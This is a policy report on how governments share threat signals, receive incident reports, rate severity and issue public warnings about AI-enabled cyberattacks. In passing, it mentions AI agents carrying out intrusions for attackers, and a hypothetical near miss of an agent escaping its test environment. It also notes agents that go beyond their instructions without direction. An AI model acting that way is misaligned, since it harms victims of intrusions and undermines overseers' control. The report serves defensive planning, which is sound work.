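The format would give most weight to what attackers find hardest to change. An agent can switch to a new network address in seconds, but an attacker who wants to steal a database still has to find it, read it and get the data out. CrowdStrike reported that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware, so defenders often had no malicious file to fingerprint. Turning a description of a method into an automatic search is harder than searching for a list of addresses, and researchers are still working out how to do it.

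An industry group such as the Agentic AI Foundation could write the first version of the standard quickly, and NIST or another trusted standards body could take over later. Small organisations would gain most because they could read the alerts without joining anything. Attackers could also read the alerts and change their methods, so companies would have to decide how much detail to publish and when. The standard also can't help with attacks that nobody has noticed.

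### An exchange for signals

Mittelsteadt and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. AI and cloud companies would send it signs of misuse as they occur, and its analysts would look for patterns that no member could see alone. For example, one AI company might see a customer ask about a particular type of mail server, while another sees a customer ask for help with stolen passwords. A cloud company might see one rented machine contact both services. Each event could be innocent, but together they might justify warning the owners of those servers.

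The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat fraud and scams, is the model for sharing data across organisations. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals are new to the organisations that receive them. This is good evidence that large technology companies will share data about fraud. However, the number of signals does not measure how much fraud the exchange prevents, and data about the misuse of AI is more sensitive because it can include private conversations.

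Another precedent is CRISP, a programme in which North American electricity companies install devices that automatically send data about their network traffic to a central team, which searches it for attacks on the sector. The programme covers about 70% of the market. An AI version could place similar sensors where customers' requests reach a company's models, or link the decoys that members already run.

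Attackers could avoid the exchange by choosing companies outside it, so small and foreign providers would need to join. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, restricts membership to organisations that develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which leaves out some of the cloud companies whose records would be useful. But more members mean more people who could leak the data, and companies share less with members they don't trust. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest an inner group for the most sensitive information.

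### The proposed US centre

The US government has planned something similar since July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The US government's AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The official, Nick Andersen, said the government did not want to duplicate what companies might already be doing. The government does not appear to have announced a launch since then. IACI's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) describes a separate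 centre, also called the AI-ISAC, which a private association has opened in Florida.

Other US programmes address only part of the problem. The vulnerability clearinghouse started in July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Knowing about a flaw helps an organisation fix it, but doesn't reveal who is exploiting it. In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the sharing centre for state and local governments, to help those governments use AI in their defences. The pilot might help a town council interpret its own alerts, but it is not an exchange for AI companies' misuse data.

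Companies also need to know that sharing information won't get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability for some kinds of sharing, but Congress set it to lapse on 11 December 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators asked for a ten-year renewal. In November a White House task force on AI discussed how to encourage these operators to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. CISA, the agency with the most experience working with them, has had no visible role in the task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle without CISA (*As the White House touts its AI task force*).

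### Five alarms in one day

Pooling alerts can cause new mistakes, because unrelated false alarms can look like a campaign. Suppose 30 organisations share their alerts, each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, and five report an alarm on the same morning.

If false alarms are independent, the chance that five particular organisations have one and the other 25 do not is 0.01<sup>5</sup> × 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or about 7.8 in 100 billion. There are 142,506 ways to choose five organisations out of 30, so the chance of exactly five false alarms is about 0.0000111. Adding the chances of six or more brings the chance of at least five to 0.0000116, or about 1 in 86,000. At least five false alarms would therefore occur on the same day about once in 237 years, so an analyst who saw five alarms in a day would have good reason to suspect an attack.

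Now suppose that 20 of the 30 organisations use the same security product. On one day in 200, its maker sends out a faulty update that causes a false alarm at every customer. Days with at least five false alarms now occur about once in 200 days, more than 400 times as often as before. Each customer can still have a false alarm on 1% of days, half from faulty updates and half from other causes, so no organisation could see the difference in its own records.

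Assuming that false alarms are independent can therefore make an analyst far too confident that an attack is happening. Suppose that real campaigns set off alarms at five or more of these organisations on one day in 1,000. An analyst who assumes independence would think a day with five or more alarms had a 99% chance of being an attack (0.001 ÷ 0.0010116). When the faulty updates are included, the chance is about 17% (0.001 ÷ 0.006).

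The analyst should therefore find out what the affected organisations have in common before announcing a campaign. If some of them don't use the product, a faulty update is a less likely explanation. If all of them do, an attack is still possible, because an intruder who reached customers through the product would leave the same pattern. The analyst can also install the update on a clean test computer. If the alarm goes off there too, the update is the cause, and the maker has to find out whether the fault is a mistake or something an attacker added.

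The number of alarms that should cause concern also depends on how many organisations take part. If each member has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day, an exchange with 3,000 members will average 30 false alarms a day, so five alarms would not suggest an attack. As well as the alerts, the exchange needs to know each member's usual alarm rate and who its suppliers are.

### Privacy, trade secrets and open models

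The records that would best reveal an attack are often private. Chatbot conversations can contain medical details, legal problems or a company's unreleased code, and most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with storing detailed logs in case they prove useful. A government-run exchange could make users and companies more reluctant to share data.

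Companies also have secrets to protect. An agent's identifier might reveal which model a hospital uses and which tasks the hospital has automated. AI companies may not want rivals to learn how many customers they have or how their safeguards work. A break-in at the exchange could expose all of this at once and show attackers which methods defenders can detect.

Cryptography can reduce these problems. Two companies could check whether the same network address appears in both their records without showing each other the rest. Methods such as secure multi-party computation make this possible, but they are slower and more complicated than exchanging hashes of the addresses. Hashes would give too little protection because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find which address produced each hash. Mittelsteadt and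 colleagues also call for research into the smallest amount of data that would reveal an attack. This research should come before companies agree to share anything as sensitive as conversations, because nobody yet knows whether they are needed to detect attacks.

Open-weight models are a more basic limit on detection, because an attacker who runs one on private hardware leaves no record for AI companies to share through the exchange. A cloud company might notice an attacker who rents its computers, but it may struggle to tell the attacker's work from a legitimate customer's without inspecting private data. This gap will widen if open models keep improving. In April 2026, the open model GLM-5.1 already scored higher than some closed competitors on a test of vulnerability analysis.

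AI companies' records would still be useful against attackers who want the strongest closed models for the hardest steps. To detect other attackers, defenders have to rely on activity inside victims' networks, which an AI agent has to enter whichever model it runs on. A government that can fund only one of the five mechanisms should probably start with decoys and pool their results. Decoys are cheap, hold no customer data, and can detect an attacker whose model no company controls.

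## How governments receive incident reports and judge severity

Even a government with good decoys learns about most attacks from somebody else, usually a victim, a supplier or a security company. Officials must then work out how much harm an attack is doing and whether other reports describe the same attack. Their judgement affects who gets help and the seniority of the people running the response.

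Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* reports that Britain's NCSC received 1,727 tips between September 2024 and August 2025. Only 429 of them, about a quarter, needed the agency's support. It rated 204 of these incidents as nationally significant, up from 89 a year earlier, but placed none in the top category. The increase in nationally significant incidents could come from more serious attacks, victims reporting more of them, or both.

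### Who has to report, and how fast

Laws on ordinary cyber incidents require victims or the makers of the product involved to report them, while laws on AI require developers to report.

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline and recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, US | Larger critical infrastructure organisations and some smaller ones | Substantial incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a payment; CISA | Awaiting final rule |
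| NIS2, EU | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, with some exceptions | Significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report a month later; national authority or response team | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Makers of hardware and software | Flaws under attack; severe incidents affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report later; national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting duty in force since September 2026 |
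| AI Act, Article 55, EU | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the Commission's AI Office | In force |
| AI Act, Article 73, EU | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; national authority | Depends on the unsettled date for high-risk systems |
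| Frontier AI act, California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; state emergency office | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours; state office | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| NIS Regulations 2018, UK | Essential services and some digital providers | Incidents that seriously affect the service | 72 hours; regulator | In force |
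| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, UK | The same, plus IT service providers and data centres | Also significant intrusions that have not yet disrupted a service | Notice in 24 hours, report in 72; regulator and NCSC | Before Parliament |

The largest gap is in the United States. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House for review a year later. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending in early November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Some private companies must report to other bodies, such as defence contractors, which report to the Pentagon.

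The draft rule, published in 2024, would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate cited by Poireault (2026) in *US*. These include most organisations above small-business size in 16 critical sectors, and some kinds of organisation of any size, such as communications providers and many hospitals. A local government serving fewer than 50,000 people would generally be exempt. CISA could subpoena an organisation that failed to report. Organisations would have to keep logs and other evidence for two years. The law would protect their reports from freedom-of-information requests and from use as evidence against them in enforcement actions.

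CISA estimated in 2024 that the rule would produce about 210,000 reports by 2033. Spread evenly over eight years, that is roughly 26,000 a year, or 72 a day, about 15 times as many as the NCSC received. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other federal rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into the overlap. A narrower scope would make the volume easier to handle, but it would probably exclude more small organisations, which attackers who use AI to search for exposed systems also target.

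The EU's NIS2 directive requires victims to report incidents in stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the victim must send an early warning, which mainly has to indicate whether the victim suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The victim can send it before anyone knows the cause, which makes it useful in a fast-moving attack. EU governments had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late.

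The Cyber Resilience Act also requires reports from manufacturers, starting on 11 September 2026 according to *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026). If attackers exploit a flaw in a mail server sold in the EU, its maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it. A small council that uses the server may have no duty to report. For a systemic attack, the maker's report is probably more valuable than the council's, because the maker hears from many customers who cannot see each other's problems.

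California's AI law counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a "catastrophic" risk, which it defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A repeat of the September 2025 Claude Code campaign would probably not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days.

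In Britain, the 2018 regulations require a report only once an incident has seriously affected a service. A power company may therefore not report an intruder who has gained administrator access but not yet used it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close this gap. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December. The Bill would also require IT service providers, data centres and some digital services to identify customers likely to have suffered from an incident and keep them informed.

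Ministers have started to add AI to the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October that would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. The government also proposed that information under the Bill be shared internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government is considering how to identify and report near misses. A near miss might be an agent that escaped its test environment but harmed nobody. The government could learn a lot from near misses, but companies have little reason to volunteer them.

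All these deadlines are long compared with the time an attack takes. An intruder who needs three hours to gain privileged access could complete 24 such intrusions, one after another, before a 72-hour report was due. A report that takes three days can still help officials link incidents and warn later targets, but officials need to hear sooner to help the first few dozen victims. In the United States, such early reporting is mostly voluntary.

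### Reporting by choice

A company that has just been attacked has good reasons to say nothing, because anything it tells the government could reach a regulator, a newspaper or a customer who wants to sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious network address, with each other or with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over the sharing itself and from antitrust claims, and exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information requests.

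Congress has let this law lapse several times and renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) explains why a longer renewal is stuck. The House's annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate's does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long extension to include limits on CISA, whose past work he says threatened free speech. The Biden administration denied this. The Trump administration has asked for a renewal without conditions.

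Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that on 8 December the House published a stopgap spending bill that would extend the law again. The bill would fund the government until 19 March. If the law lapses again, companies could still use a separate programme for critical infrastructure information to ask CISA to protect what they submit from disclosure. But they would lose much of their protection when they warn each other, which is often faster than going through CISA. Even if the law is renewed briefly, a company is unlikely to build an automatic sharing system that relies on legal protection that may end in the spring.

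The White House is asking regulators to promote voluntary reporting. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that the government fears it does not know enough about growing threats. But regulators are among the bodies companies are most afraid to tell. It would help if regulators promised not to open an investigation based on a voluntary report alone.

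In January 2025, CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for incidents that involve AI systems. It describes how AI developers and deployers can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with that information. CISA says that about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries shaped the text through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imagined incident. Microsoft and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the exercises.

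Such exercises are good at revealing when two organisations each expect the other to make a phone call. They are much less useful for predicting whether companies will share information during a real incident, when their customers and lawyers are involved. The playbook also predates the first well-documented campaign in which AI agents did most of the work. It deals mainly with incidents in AI systems, so it is of limited use to a hospital that has no AI but is attacked by someone else's AI agents. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, and the autumn's attacks would justify an update.

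International arrangements are looser still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An attack that used Google's model against American hospitals could therefore fall entirely outside the agreement. The promise may still be useful if the signatories agree on contact points and a common form, which they could do without the United States or China.

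### What CISA can do with a report

CISA needs staff to read the reports, but it lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, going from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was close to recruiting for many of its vacant posts and was setting up a new structure for working with industry. New staff need time for security clearance and training, so CISA may not get the full benefit before the reporting rule takes effect. If each of the estimated 72 daily reports took an analyst an hour to read, CISA would need about nine analysts on eight-hour shifts every day of the year, not counting time to follow up with victims.

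Better forms can save some of that time. On 9 November CISA introduced a web form that asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and uses MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe the attacker's activity. The agency expects this to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. That seems right, because software can compare ticked boxes much more easily than free text. On the first day, though, many victims know little more than that their screens are blank, which limits what the form can collect.

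CISA's place in AI policy is less certain than its place in incident response. On 4 October, President Trump announced a White House task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted at the time that CISA was missing from it. If CISA remains off the task force, one part of the government will receive reports from AI companies about misuse of their models while another receives reports from victims. Officials would then have to combine the two sets of reports by hand during an attack to learn whether they describe the same event.

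A simple remedy would be to give CISA a seat on the task force and route AI companies' reports to the same people who read victims' reports. The task force could keep its policy role. AI companies may talk less freely to CISA, which will soon have subpoena powers, than to the White House, but CISA has received confidential, voluntary reports from companies for years.

### Four ways to rate severity

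Governments rate incidents so that staff in different agencies can quickly agree on how much effort each incident deserves. The main scales measure different things, and two of them number severity in opposite directions.

| Scale | Range | What the rating depends on | What a high rating leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US severity schema | 0 to 5, with 5 the worst | Likely effect on health and safety, security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence | From level 3, a joint group of federal agencies |
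| UK NCSC categories | 6 to 1, with 1 the worst | Effect on essential services, government, the population and the economy, and the size of the victim | At category 1, leadership by ministers |
| EU large-scale incident | Yes or no | Disruption beyond one country's capacity, or a significant effect on at least two countries | Coordination through the EU's cyber crisis network |
| UK Cyber Monitoring Centre | 1 to 5, with 5 the worst | Financial loss in the UK and the number of organisations affected | A public report |

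The US schema dates from 2016 and rates incidents mostly by their likely effects. A level 3 incident is likely to have a "demonstrable" impact on, for example, public health, and a level 4 incident a "significant" one. A level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to lives, to the stability of the government or to critical services on a wide scale. The government calls any incident at level 3 or above "significant" and can set up a joint group in which the FBI leads the investigation and CISA leads the work of helping victims. The distinction between "demonstrable" and "significant" impact leaves a lot of room for judgement, so two agencies with the same facts could easily choose different levels.

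A "significant incident" declaration is separate, despite the similar name. Under a 2021 law, the Secretary of Homeland Security can make one, after consulting the national cyber director, if a significant incident has occurred or is imminent and ordinary resources are unlikely to be enough. The declaration gives CISA access to a special response fund and lasts up to 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. An attack can reach level 4 without justifying a declaration if the victims and their insurers can pay for the recovery themselves.

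The NCSC's categories put more weight on who the victim is. An incident is category 4 if it seriously affects a medium-sized company, category 3 if it seriously affects a large organisation or a local council, and category 2 if it seriously affects central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy. Category 1, a "national cyber emergency", requires sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. These definitions are quick to apply, but they work best when assessing one victim at a time.

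The EU's test for a large-scale incident depends partly on which country is attacked. An attack that overwhelmed Malta's response team would count as large-scale, while Germany might handle the same attack by itself. The test makes sense for deciding who needs outside help, but it makes the label a poor measure of harm. A count of large-scale incidents would depend as much on national budgets as on what attackers did.

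### Scores for the cost of an attack

The Cyber Monitoring Centre is an independent British non-profit that began publishing ratings of cyber events in 2025. Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, chairs the committee that decides the ratings. The Centre assesses events that affect several organisations and could cost the UK at least £100 million, and it aims to publish a rating within about 30 days. Insurers can use the ratings to compare events. The public can also see how the Centre estimated a loss, which government ratings rarely allow.

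The Centre's first score was for the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in April 2025. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks, and some Co-op shops ran short of food. The Centre rated the two attacks as one category 2 event and put the cost at £270–440 million, including losses at suppliers and other partners. It combined them because they came close together and used similar methods, and because one group had claimed responsibility for both. It left out an attack on Harrods in the same period because it had too little information about the cause and effects.

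The attack on Jaguar Land Rover that August reached category 3. The carmaker stopped production for about five weeks, and the Centre estimated that more than 5,000 British organisations lost money, many of them suppliers and dealers. It estimated the total loss at £1.9 billion, a figure Martin (2026) cites in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. The Centre gave a range of £1.6–2.1 billion, depending on how soon production would recover. It said the carmaker bore more than half of the cost.

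Most of the damage to suppliers came from lost orders, since nobody had broken into their computers. The Centre calls such events systemic because the losses spread. The Jaguar Land Rover case is less clearly systemic by the stricter test of shared software, suppliers or methods, because what the suppliers shared was a customer. Patching software or changing passwords at each supplier would not have helped. They needed cash until the factories reopened, and the government responded with a loan guarantee for the carmaker.

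These scores come too late to guide a response. They also count only what the Centre can express in money, which is reasonable for insurers but leaves out much of the harm when the victims are hospitals.

### Forty hospitals and one supplier

Suppose a company in England handles blood-test orders and results for 40 hospitals. At two o'clock on a Monday morning, an attacker encrypts its systems. Laboratories start phoning through urgent results, and hospitals postpone operations that might need a transfusion. In June 2024, a similar attack on the pathology company Synnovis disrupted several London hospitals for months. One of the hospital trusts later said a long wait for a blood-test result had contributed to a patient's death.

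Current UK law requires the hospitals to report within 72 hours if the effect on their services is serious enough. The supplier generally has to report only if the attacker has also exposed patients' data in a way that puts them at risk, and then it reports to the Information Commissioner. The government could therefore receive 40 accurate reports of the outage, none of which describes its cause. The Bill would let regulators designate such a supplier as critical and require it to report directly.

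Each report on its own describes a serious effect on a large organisation, so each would be category 3. The NCSC has no formula for combining 40 category 3 incidents into a higher category. An official has to notice that every report names the same supplier and rate them as one event, which belongs in category 2 because it has a serious effect on essential services.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre would add up the losses. If each of the 40 hospitals loses £60,000 a day in extra staff costs and postponed work during a 21-day outage, and the supplier spends £15 million on recovery, the total is 40 × £60,000 × 21 + £15 million, or £65.4 million.

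| What officials know | NCSC category | Cyber Monitoring Centre |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital has reported an outage | 3 | Too early |
| All 40 reports name one supplier | 2 | Too early |
| Service returns after 21 days, at a cost of £65.4 million | 2 | Below £100 million, so probably no score |
| The same, but patients died because of delays | 1 is possible | Still below £100 million |
| The outage lasts 36 days, at a cost of £101.4 million | 2, or 1 if the consequences are severe | High enough to consider a score |

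So the same attack could be one category below a national emergency on one scale and too small to appear on the other. Both results are valid because the scales measure different harms. The NCSC's rating changes if someone dies, even though a death adds almost nothing to the financial loss. Another 15 days of disruption would add £36 million to that loss but might not change the NCSC's category. If the attack had hit American hospitals, the US schema would probably put it at level 3 or 4, depending on whether officials called the effect on health demonstrable or significant.

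A minister who hears "category 2" needs to know which scale it comes from. The Marks & Spencer and Co-op attacks were also category 2, but on the Centre's scale, where 2 is near the bottom. Officials would avoid confusion by stating what the number means, for instance "a serious effect on essential services, category 2 of 6".

### Whether AI use should change the rating

Suppose the investigators conclude on Wednesday that an AI agent broke into the supplier. The hospitals are no worse off than they were on Tuesday, and the same operations are still on hold, so there is no reason to raise a rating of the present harm.

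The forecast does change, because agents may have tried hundreds of other targets in the same night. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are built to handle. Officials should therefore contact similar suppliers at once and review the rating every few hours instead of daily. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government would set up a specialist capability for major incidents involving agents. His plan also covers agents that go beyond their instructions without an attacker directing them.

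Adding a severity level to every attack that used AI would be simpler and would ensure that senior people paid attention, but it would make agencies spend more on a minor AI-enabled intrusion than on a conventional one that had closed an emergency department. Evidence of AI use also often arrives late, and some of it may exist only in an AI company's records. Victims have a motive to blame AI, since an AI-enabled attack sounds harder to prevent than one that used a stolen password.

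The better solution is to record two ratings, one for the harm so far and one for the harm officials expect over the next day or two. In the hospital case, the first might stay at category 2 while the second rose to category 1 if investigators found traces of the same agent at two more suppliers. Evidence of AI use would count towards the second rating only.

### Why the attacker's name should wait

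Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, usually takes much longer than the decisions that depend on severity. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts within a day, but the US government didn't publicly blame North Korea until seven months later. A severity rating based on attribution would have come too late to help the hospitals, which needed the same support whoever had written the worm.

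Some official methods still mix the harm an incident causes with who caused it. CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System rates incidents from 0 to 100 using factors that include the type of attacker, the effect on services and the difficulty of recovery. Two hospitals with identical outages could get different scores if investigators had identified a capable attacker in one case and nobody in the other.

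Knowing who carried out an attack can help predict further harm. A criminal who wants a ransom may provide a key that unlocks the data, while a state that wants to do damage will not. A state may also have left itself a way back in for use in a crisis. These are good reasons to let a well-supported attribution affect the forecast, with a stated level of confidence, but rating the present harm doesn't require it.

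Naming a state can also have consequences unrelated to how badly an attack hurts people. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from some very damaging state-backed attacks. If a high rating implied that a state was responsible, hospitals might end up arguing with their insurers over a conclusion officials had reached in a hurry. Governments would also have a diplomatic reason to choose a lower rating when they did not want to accuse anyone.

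Officials need to know whether one attacker is behind several incidents, because that affects how many victims they count together. They can often establish this without identifying the attacker. If someone used the same stolen password to break into the blood-test company and two other hospital suppliers, the three attacks count as one event even if nobody finds out who stole it.

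## How a government decides to warn the public, and what it says

A serious attack may not call for a public warning if people can do nothing to protect themselves, because the warning would mostly frighten them. A much smaller attack may justify a warning if a simple precaution would stop it. Officials usually have to decide before they are sure the attack is real.

### When a warning is worth it

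Let p be the probability that an attack is real, B the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm, such as shops closing for nothing. As when a company decides whether to isolate its order server, the expected gain, p × B, has to exceed the expected loss, (1 − p) × C. It does so when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the benefit of warning about a real attack, B, is 9 and the harm from a false alarm, C, is 1. The threshold for warning is then a probability of 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the probability of an attack is 20%, the expected benefit is 1.8 and the expected harm is 0.8, so officials should issue the warning. If it is 5%, the expected benefit is 0.45 and the expected harm is 0.95, so they should wait. B must be a net figure because precautions do some harm even when the attack is real.

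The rule allows many false alarms. If officials issued every warning at exactly 10% probability, nine out of ten would be wrong and the warnings would only break even. Roulston and Smith apply similar reasoning to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. The villagers stopped listening when about 67% of the alarms had been false, although tolerating a rate as high as 90% might have been rational.

People may also stop listening after false alarms, and Roulston and Smith (2004) show that a higher threshold for warning can then be better. Suppose officials see ten weak signs of an attack over several years, each with a 12% chance of being real, and two strong signs, each with a 90% chance. With B at 9 and C at 1, officials following the simple rule would warn all twelve times. If everyone complies, the weak signs contribute 10 × (0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1) = 2 and the strong ones 2 × (0.9 × 9 − 0.1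 × 1) = 16, a total of 18. If the false alarms lead half the public to ignore every warning, the total falls to 9. If officials warn only about the two strong signs and everyone still complies, the total is 16.

It is not clear how quickly people stop heeding warnings after false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996, found that earlier false alarms had little effect on decisions to evacuate. But Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. There is no comparable evidence for cyberattacks, which people can't see approaching as they can a storm.

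Officials can include lost trust in the calculation. If it raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 2, the threshold becomes 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. A warning can also prompt the attackers to hide or hurry, and point others to the same flaw. If this reduces B from 9 to 7, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. But the public may also lose trust if it later learns that officials knew about a real attack and said nothing. If avoiding that adds 3 to B, B becomes 10 and the threshold falls to 17%.

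The analyst who saw five alarms in one day estimated a 17% chance of a real campaign. That is high enough to issue a warning if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 22%, and with the last set of figures the decision is too close to call. When the answer depends this much on guesses, spending an hour installing the suspect update on a test computer is probably more useful than making another round of estimates. In the meantime, officials can also warn a smaller group of people.

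### Choosing a channel

| Channel | Reach | Usual speed | What officials need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | Technical staff who follow the agency | Hours to weeks | Enough evidence to recommend a defence |
| FBI public service announcement | Readers of the FBI's website and of news reports | Days to weeks | A pattern of crime and steps people can take |
| Press briefing | Anyone following the news | An hour or two | No formal test |
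| Terrorism bulletin | News media and the public | Days | A judgement by homeland security officials about a threat or trend |
| Broadcast emergency alert | Television and radio audiences | Minutes | A qualifying type of emergency, or a presidential order |
| Mobile emergency alert | Compatible phones in a chosen area | Minutes | Usually proof of urgency, severity and certainty |

Each channel needs its own threshold because a false alarm does more harm in some than in others. Suppose a notice to security teams would prevent 4 units of harm if the attack is real, and waste 0.1 units of staff time if it isn't. The notice is worth sending if the probability of a real attack is above 0.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 2%. A false mobile alert might start a run on cash machines and jam phone lines. If a mobile alert would prevent 9 units of harm when correct and cause 3 when false, officials should wait until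 the probability passes 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. They can therefore warn security teams and suppliers first, and move to wider channels as the evidence improves.

A security advisory has the narrowest audience but can include indicators of compromise, which most of the public would not understand. FBI announcements suit precautions that anyone can take. In May 2018, the FBI asked people to restart their home and office routers because malware called VPNFilter had infected about 500,000 devices worldwide and a restart would disrupt it. This was a good use of a public warning because restarting a router took a minute and did no harm if it was uninfected.

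A press briefing is fast, and reporters can ask about anything that is unclear. But officials can't control which sentence makes the headline, and people who don't follow the news won't hear the warning.

The US Department of Homeland Security issues bulletins through its National Terrorism Advisory System. A June 2025 bulletin warned that pro-Iranian hackers were likely to carry out low-level cyberattacks during the conflict with Iran. A bulletin can describe a threat that lasts for months, but the word "terrorism" would mislead people about an attack by ordinary criminals. Broadcast and mobile alerts interrupt people, so the law restricts them more tightly.

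### When a cyberattack qualifies for a mobile alert

In the United States, most mobile alerts about dangerous events belong to a class called Imminent Threat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) requires these alerts to pass three tests:

- **Urgency:** people should act immediately or within the next hour.
- **Severity:** the threat to life or property is at least "significant".
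- **Certainty:** the event has happened, is under way or has a probability above 50%.

According to CustomsMobile's *Classification*, a copy of the rules checked in February 2026, the alert classes and tests had not changed.

The 50% threshold in the certainty test is five times the 10% threshold in the first example. Under the formula, 50% is right only when B equals C, so the regulation in effect treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed attack. That threshold is too high for an attack that could kill people, but it makes more sense for a system that loses its value if people switch it off, and subscribers can opt out of Imminent Threat alerts.

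The certainty test excludes fewer cyberattacks than the other two, because an alert can describe the effects of an attack without identifying the cause. If card payments have failed across a state, officials have observed the failure, even if nobody knows whether an attacker or a faulty update caused it.

| Event | Urgency | Severity | Certainty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers change chemical doses at a water plant | Stop drinking the water now | Threat to life | Observed | Qualifies in the area supplied |
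| An attack cuts off the emergency phone number | Use another number now | Threat to life | Observed | Qualifies |
| Card payments fail for a day | Immediate for people who need medicine | Arguable, and stronger as time passes | Observed | Borderline |
| Thieves copy a million tax records | Action can wait for days | Mainly financial | Observed | Fails on urgency |
| AI agents guess passwords at thousands of companies | Little for the public to do | Unclear | Observed | Fails |

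The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lets alerting administrators interpret the tests and decide which types of event count as imminent threats. A county that first considers the question during an attack will probably lose an hour, so administrators should work through cases like these in advance.

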